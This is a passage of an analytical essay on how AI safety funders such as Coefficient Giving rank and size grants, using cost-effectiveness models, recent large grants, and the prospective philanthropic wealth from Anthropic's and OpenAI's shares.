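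If the funder will eventually approve every project, the order should depend on what each one loses by waiting. Suppose the fellowship and the institute each lose 1 point for every 100 hours they wait. The fellowship waits 500 hours and loses 5 points if staff investigate the institute first, while the institute waits 300 hours and loses 3 if they start with the fellowship. The funder should rank projects by loss per hour of waiting divided by the hours needed to investigate, which puts the fellowship first. If the funder has only 800 hours in total and cannot fund everything, it should put the fellowship last.

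## How AI safety funders choose

AI safety funders rarely publish their estimates of benefit, so outsiders must infer which rule they follow from their statements and grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to the ratio rule, because its S-process gives each $1,000 to the applicant who would use it best. Coefficient Giving, which spends far more, describes its rule as a bar that grants must clear.

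In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, meaning that money should move between programmes until the last dollar in each does about the same amount of good. Any project that clears the cost-effectiveness bar then deserves funding. This is the best plan for divisible projects when the bar equals the shadow price. Berger also likes it because it leaves strategy to grantees, who know their fields better than a funder does.

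But Berger now wants staff to pay less attention to marginal trade-offs. Nearly every programme has a bigger budget this year, and many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above the bar. Those grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. In the invented example, moving $10M from a programme that yields 0.4 points per $1M to one that yields 0.45 gains half a point, while creating something like the evaluations group gains 16. Berger doesn't use the term, but this is an argument for looking at net benefit, particularly per hour of staff time.

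### Fewer, larger grants

Coefficient Giving committed $168M to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351M in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352M in August alone, more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because creating new organisations takes so much staff time per dollar.

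Three recent grants account for much of the change:

- $160M for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever.
- More than $70M over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers.
- $68M over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity.

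Together they total about $300M. Coefficient Giving has this calendar year made most of its grants above $20M for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity. The totals count commitments, so some of this money will reach grantees only in 2027 or later, and spending is growing more slowly than the totals.

In 2025 the technical safety team more than tripled its giving, from $46M to $157M, spread over more than 200 grants that averaged less than $0.8M each. Resolution's single grant is bigger than all of these combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round, $34M for 89 organisations, was about half the size of Redwood's grant.

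A funder's refusals are better evidence than its large grants of whether it has abandoned the ratio rule. A funder who ranks by ratio also reaches the alignment institute once the budget is big enough, and $240M covers all four invented projects under either rule. But with money to spare, a funder who followed either a bar or a ratio ranking would fund every small proposal that beats the bar. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. That fits a ranking by net benefit per hour of scarce staff time, which favours large grants.

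The refusals would also fit a simple funding bar if "good" means worthwhile but below the bar. Berger wrote in March that funding still fell well short of the opportunities, which would justify a high bar, but in the September account the main limit is staff time. Both could be true of different programmes, or the main limit may have changed within six months. Outsiders could tell which limit applied if Coefficient Giving published its estimates of benefit per dollar for its largest grants and the proposals it refused, even without naming the applicants. If the refused proposals had higher ratios than the grants, staff time must be deciding what gets funded.

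Coefficient Giving also encourages strong grantees to ask for more, including money for computing and higher salaries, though it doesn't think every organisation should grow. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had already received $36M last November. Funders should judge such an increase by what the extra money adds.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

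In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and field-building organisation, commissioned cost-effectiveness models of programmes for students and professional researchers. These models provide the most detailed public estimates for comparing the two rules.

Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work gets weights:

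- **Type of researcher.** A professor counts as 10 scientists. An engineer or a PhD student counts as 0.1.
- **Ability.** Someone ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher counts as 10.
- **Relevance.** Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counts 10 times as much as adversarial robustness. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power counts 100 times as much.
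- **Time.** Each year of delay makes research worth 20% less, so one research year today equals about six in eight years' time.

The models multiply these weights for each year of a participant's career, adjust for changes in productivity and the chance of leaving the field, and add up the yearly results. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it. In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and raises the relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. Each researcher contributes 0.6 QARYs, so the programme yields 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1M.

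The models' baseline is hiring a talented scientist to work on trojans for a year, which costs $500,000 and yields 84 QARYs. This sets a funding bar of 168 QARYs per $1M. The table applies that bar to the seven real programmes in the models. NeurIPS is one of the main machine learning conferences.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit (QARYs) | QARYs per $1M | Place by ratio | Net benefit (QARYs) | Place by net benefit |
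|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 1 | 149 | 2 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 2 | 342 | 1 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 5 | −9 | 5 |
| MLSS, a course for students | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 6 | −49 | 6 |
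| Atlas, a student fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | 7 | −1,469 | 7 |

Switching from the ratio rule to the net-benefit rule swaps only the top two interventions. The social event yields far more QARYs per dollar, but the workshop yields more than twice as many in total, and its extra cost is trivial at this bar. The rest of the order stays the same, mainly because the larger programmes happen to have much worse ratios.

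The four programmes that pass cost $230,200 together, about 0.02% of a $1 billion budget, so a funder of Coefficient Giving's present size could pay for them all without ranking them. Deciding how to spend the remaining 99.98% is harder, and the only use for that money in the models is hiring more scientists.

The rules disagree more sharply about a suggestion in the 2023 analysis. It presents a cheaper workshop, costing $35,000 and yielding 250 QARYs, as a large improvement in cost-effectiveness because it yields 7,000 QARYs per $1M instead of 3,300. But the smaller budget saves $75,000 and loses 110 QARYs. At the baseline, $75,000 buys only 12.6 QARYs, so the full workshop is better by about 97. Comparing versions of one project by their ratios often leads to this mistake. The cheaper version would be better only if the savings went to something far more cost-effective than the baseline,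 such as the models' hypothetical $50,000 prize for research on power-seeking, which yields 9,900 QARYs per $1M.

Whether the student group is worth funding depends on the bar. Another baseline in the models, a PhD student funded for five years, yields 35 QARYs per $1M. At that bar the group has a net benefit of 38 QARYs and ranks third, ahead of the Trojan Detection Challenge. A funder who can hire the scientist shouldn't use the lower bar, but the higher bar depends on the scientist's price. If a year of the same person's work cost $600,000, the bar would be 140 QARYs per $1M and the group would roughly break even. According to Berger, safety researchers at large AI companies can now earn millions of dollars a year, so the 2023 price is probably far too low.

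The benefits are also rough guesses. The figure of 150 QARYs for the social event assumes that it shifts attendees' research very slightly towards safety. The estimate was 2,100 QARYs before the modellers allowed for falling productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research. If the true figure were 15, the event would still have the second-best ratio in the table, at about 2,900 per $1M, but its net benefit would drop to 14, about the same as the prize's. No one can spend much money at that ratio, and the modellers noted that social events are harder to expand than workshops and prizes.

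The scores of student programmes depend heavily on the time discount. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would discount later research more and score the student group and Atlas even lower. Someone who thinks the most useful safety work must wait for more advanced systems would discount later research less and score them higher.

No newer estimates seem to have replaced these. Sempere's research benchmark prices the field as a whole, so it can't be used to rank individual programmes.

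### How the bar has moved since 2021

In 2021 and early 2022, when effective altruists had more money than good projects, Wildeford and others argued for looking beyond small projects with excellent ratios. One new source of money was the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100M in its first year, and it gave individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement, a practice called regranting.

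FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paused most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which included AI safety, while it reconsidered its funding bar. It resumed in early 2023 with a higher bar. It was right to raise it, because the field had lost a large part of its expected budget, so each remaining dollar could do more good. The Future Fund's regranting ended with the fund, though other organisations have since revived the practice.

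A higher bar hurts large, moderately good projects most. If the bar had risen from 0.4 to 0.7 points per $1M, a funder who approved the invented institute in 2021 should have turned it down in 2023, even with the same plans and staff.

Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare nonprofit, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They have had little chance to apply that lesson in AI safety. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is about 19 times the $53 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders directed in their 2026 main round.

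The growth since 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that the bar has fallen. A bigger budget lowers the shadow price, but better projects raise it, and both have changed. Berger says that more capable AI systems made experimental safety research easier, so by early 2025 technical safety work was limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a lack of promising research directions. If so, a funder could spend three times as much at the same bar. Berger doesn't give a number for the bar in his letter or say which way it has moved.

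The kinds of grant have changed more visibly. In its first years Coefficient Giving mostly funded training programmes and young research centres, with few conditions. An open call for technical research dominated the technical safety team's growth in 2025. In 2026 the funder has shifted towards big renewals and new organisations, and it now looks for founders itself.

Berger uses a 2019 grant to defend early bets. Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project by some Stanford students, which became MATS. The first cohort under that name had 5 fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Neither rule would have picked out this grant in advance, because any honest estimate of its benefit would have been small and very uncertain. Like a pilot, it was valuable because it gave the funder a chance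 to learn whether the project worked and then expand it. But Berger chose the example because it succeeded, and an estimate of what such grants are worth would have to include the ones that failed.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI wealth would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would spend about $37 billion annually. Berger, speaking to Smith, rounded this to $40 billion and compared it with four or five Gates Foundations. Ransohoff assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, at $83 a share.

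In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) separates Anthropic's promises into three channels. The table values them at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November, and also includes the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is | Aimed at AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | Anthropic has already contributed the shares, but has set no timetable for giving | Not specifically |
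| Employees' pledges and Anthropic's matching gifts | $70B | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days | Each donor decides |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118B | Not legally binding | Undecided |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B at the end of 2025 | The foundation owns it, mostly as OpenAI shares | One part of one programme |

Very little of this is committed to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company and wants its fund to make other kinds of giving possible. The only use Anthropic has mentioned for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Its filing for the share sale describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the amounts, timing and recipients open. Anthropic has separately given $40M this year to Public First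 Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending, which the fund's shares can't pay for.

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that it would invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. AI resilience covers children's use of AI, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. The model safety work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic research, but Taylor doesn't say how much of the money will go to it.

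The foundation's published grants so far suggest other priorities. It is spending more than $125M on health data, according to Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and $50M on 163 community nonprofits, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). It also gives away only a small share of its holdings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that about $140.2 billion of the $167 billion is equity and $26.8 billion is rights to further shares. The foundation gave away about $41M in 2025, or 0.025% of that total. The Chinese news report IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) puts its newly approved commitments at $1 billion in eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid. That is a huge increase, but still only 0.6% of the holdings, compared with the 10% a year in Ransohoff's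 estimate.

If Anthropic's fund and its employees gave away a tenth of their $144 billion each year, 7% of that spending would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But the money could shrink before anyone spends it. The fund, the pledges and the matching gifts lost about $12 billion in value between 19 and 23 November. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the concern that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how highly investors value those companies.

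### Large projects and lower standards

More funding should favour large projects because it lowers the cost-effectiveness bar, which raises net benefit most for the most expensive projects. A shortage of grantmakers also favours large projects. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow now, partly so that they can use the new money well when it comes. New donors may also favour large projects, since Olson expects them to copy start-up culture by giving flexible money and making ambitious bets.

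Employees' gifts could work against this. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and about half take part in the donation programme, so pledges and matching gifts average roughly $26M per participant. A few people probably account for much of that, and the typical participant could not pay for a $160M institute alone. Donors who act separately will tend to top up existing groups or fund small ones, and ranking by ratio works well for gifts of that size. If they pool their money through a fund or follow Coefficient Giving's advice, they could again fund large projects. Shorb expects midsize donors to play an outsize role in animal welfare, and the same could happen in AI safety.

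If a funder's budget doubles, it should approve projects it would once have refused. The average benefit-cost ratio of its grants will then fall, which is a sign that it is using the new money properly. A fall in standards is harmful when the funder's estimates get worse or the same work costs more.

Faster decisions can make estimates worse. Suppose hurried investigations double the typical error in the evaluations group's estimated ratio from 0.1 to 0.2, equal to the spread of true ratios. The weight on the estimate then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the shrunk ratio from 0.72 to 0.6. The group still passes a bar of 0.4, but a funder who keeps taking estimates at face value will approve more projects that don't deserve it. Lowering the bar at the same time makes these errors harder to notice, because the list is then supposed to include weak projects.

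Costs can rise without any extra benefit. The evaluations group spends $25M of its $40M budget on staff. If competition for the same researchers raises salaries by 40%, the group costs $50M and still yields 32 points. Its ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.64 and its net benefit from 16 points to 12. Higher salaries are worth paying if they attract people from AI companies or other fields, and Coefficient Giving says it wants its grantees to compete for top talent. Higher salaries achieve much less if safety groups are mostly bidding against each other.

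Several people who work with donors doubt that the money will move quickly. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money is hard and "not an automatic step". The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away, although the sense of urgency around AI may change that. *What should we do about all this AI money?*, in the magazine Asterisk, introduces a July debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich with the related question of whether donors can find enough talented people to run things.

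Berger also worries about the opposite error. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200M from donors other than its main funder, more than double the 2024 amount, and Berger expects that working with more donors will tempt it to become cautious. Caution would hurt projects like the early MATS, which looked odd and unproven, more than it would hurt an institute led by a well-known researcher.

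Funders also have to choose a bar before they know how much money they will have. Suppose the bar will be 0.3 points per $1M if new donors arrive and 0.4 if they don't. A $10M project that yields 3.5 points clears the lower bar by half a point and misses the higher one by half a point. If the project can't wait, the funder should pay for it only if the new money is more likely than not to arrive. Charities that hired staff in 2022 because FTX had promised them money made the same bet, and the money didn't arrive.
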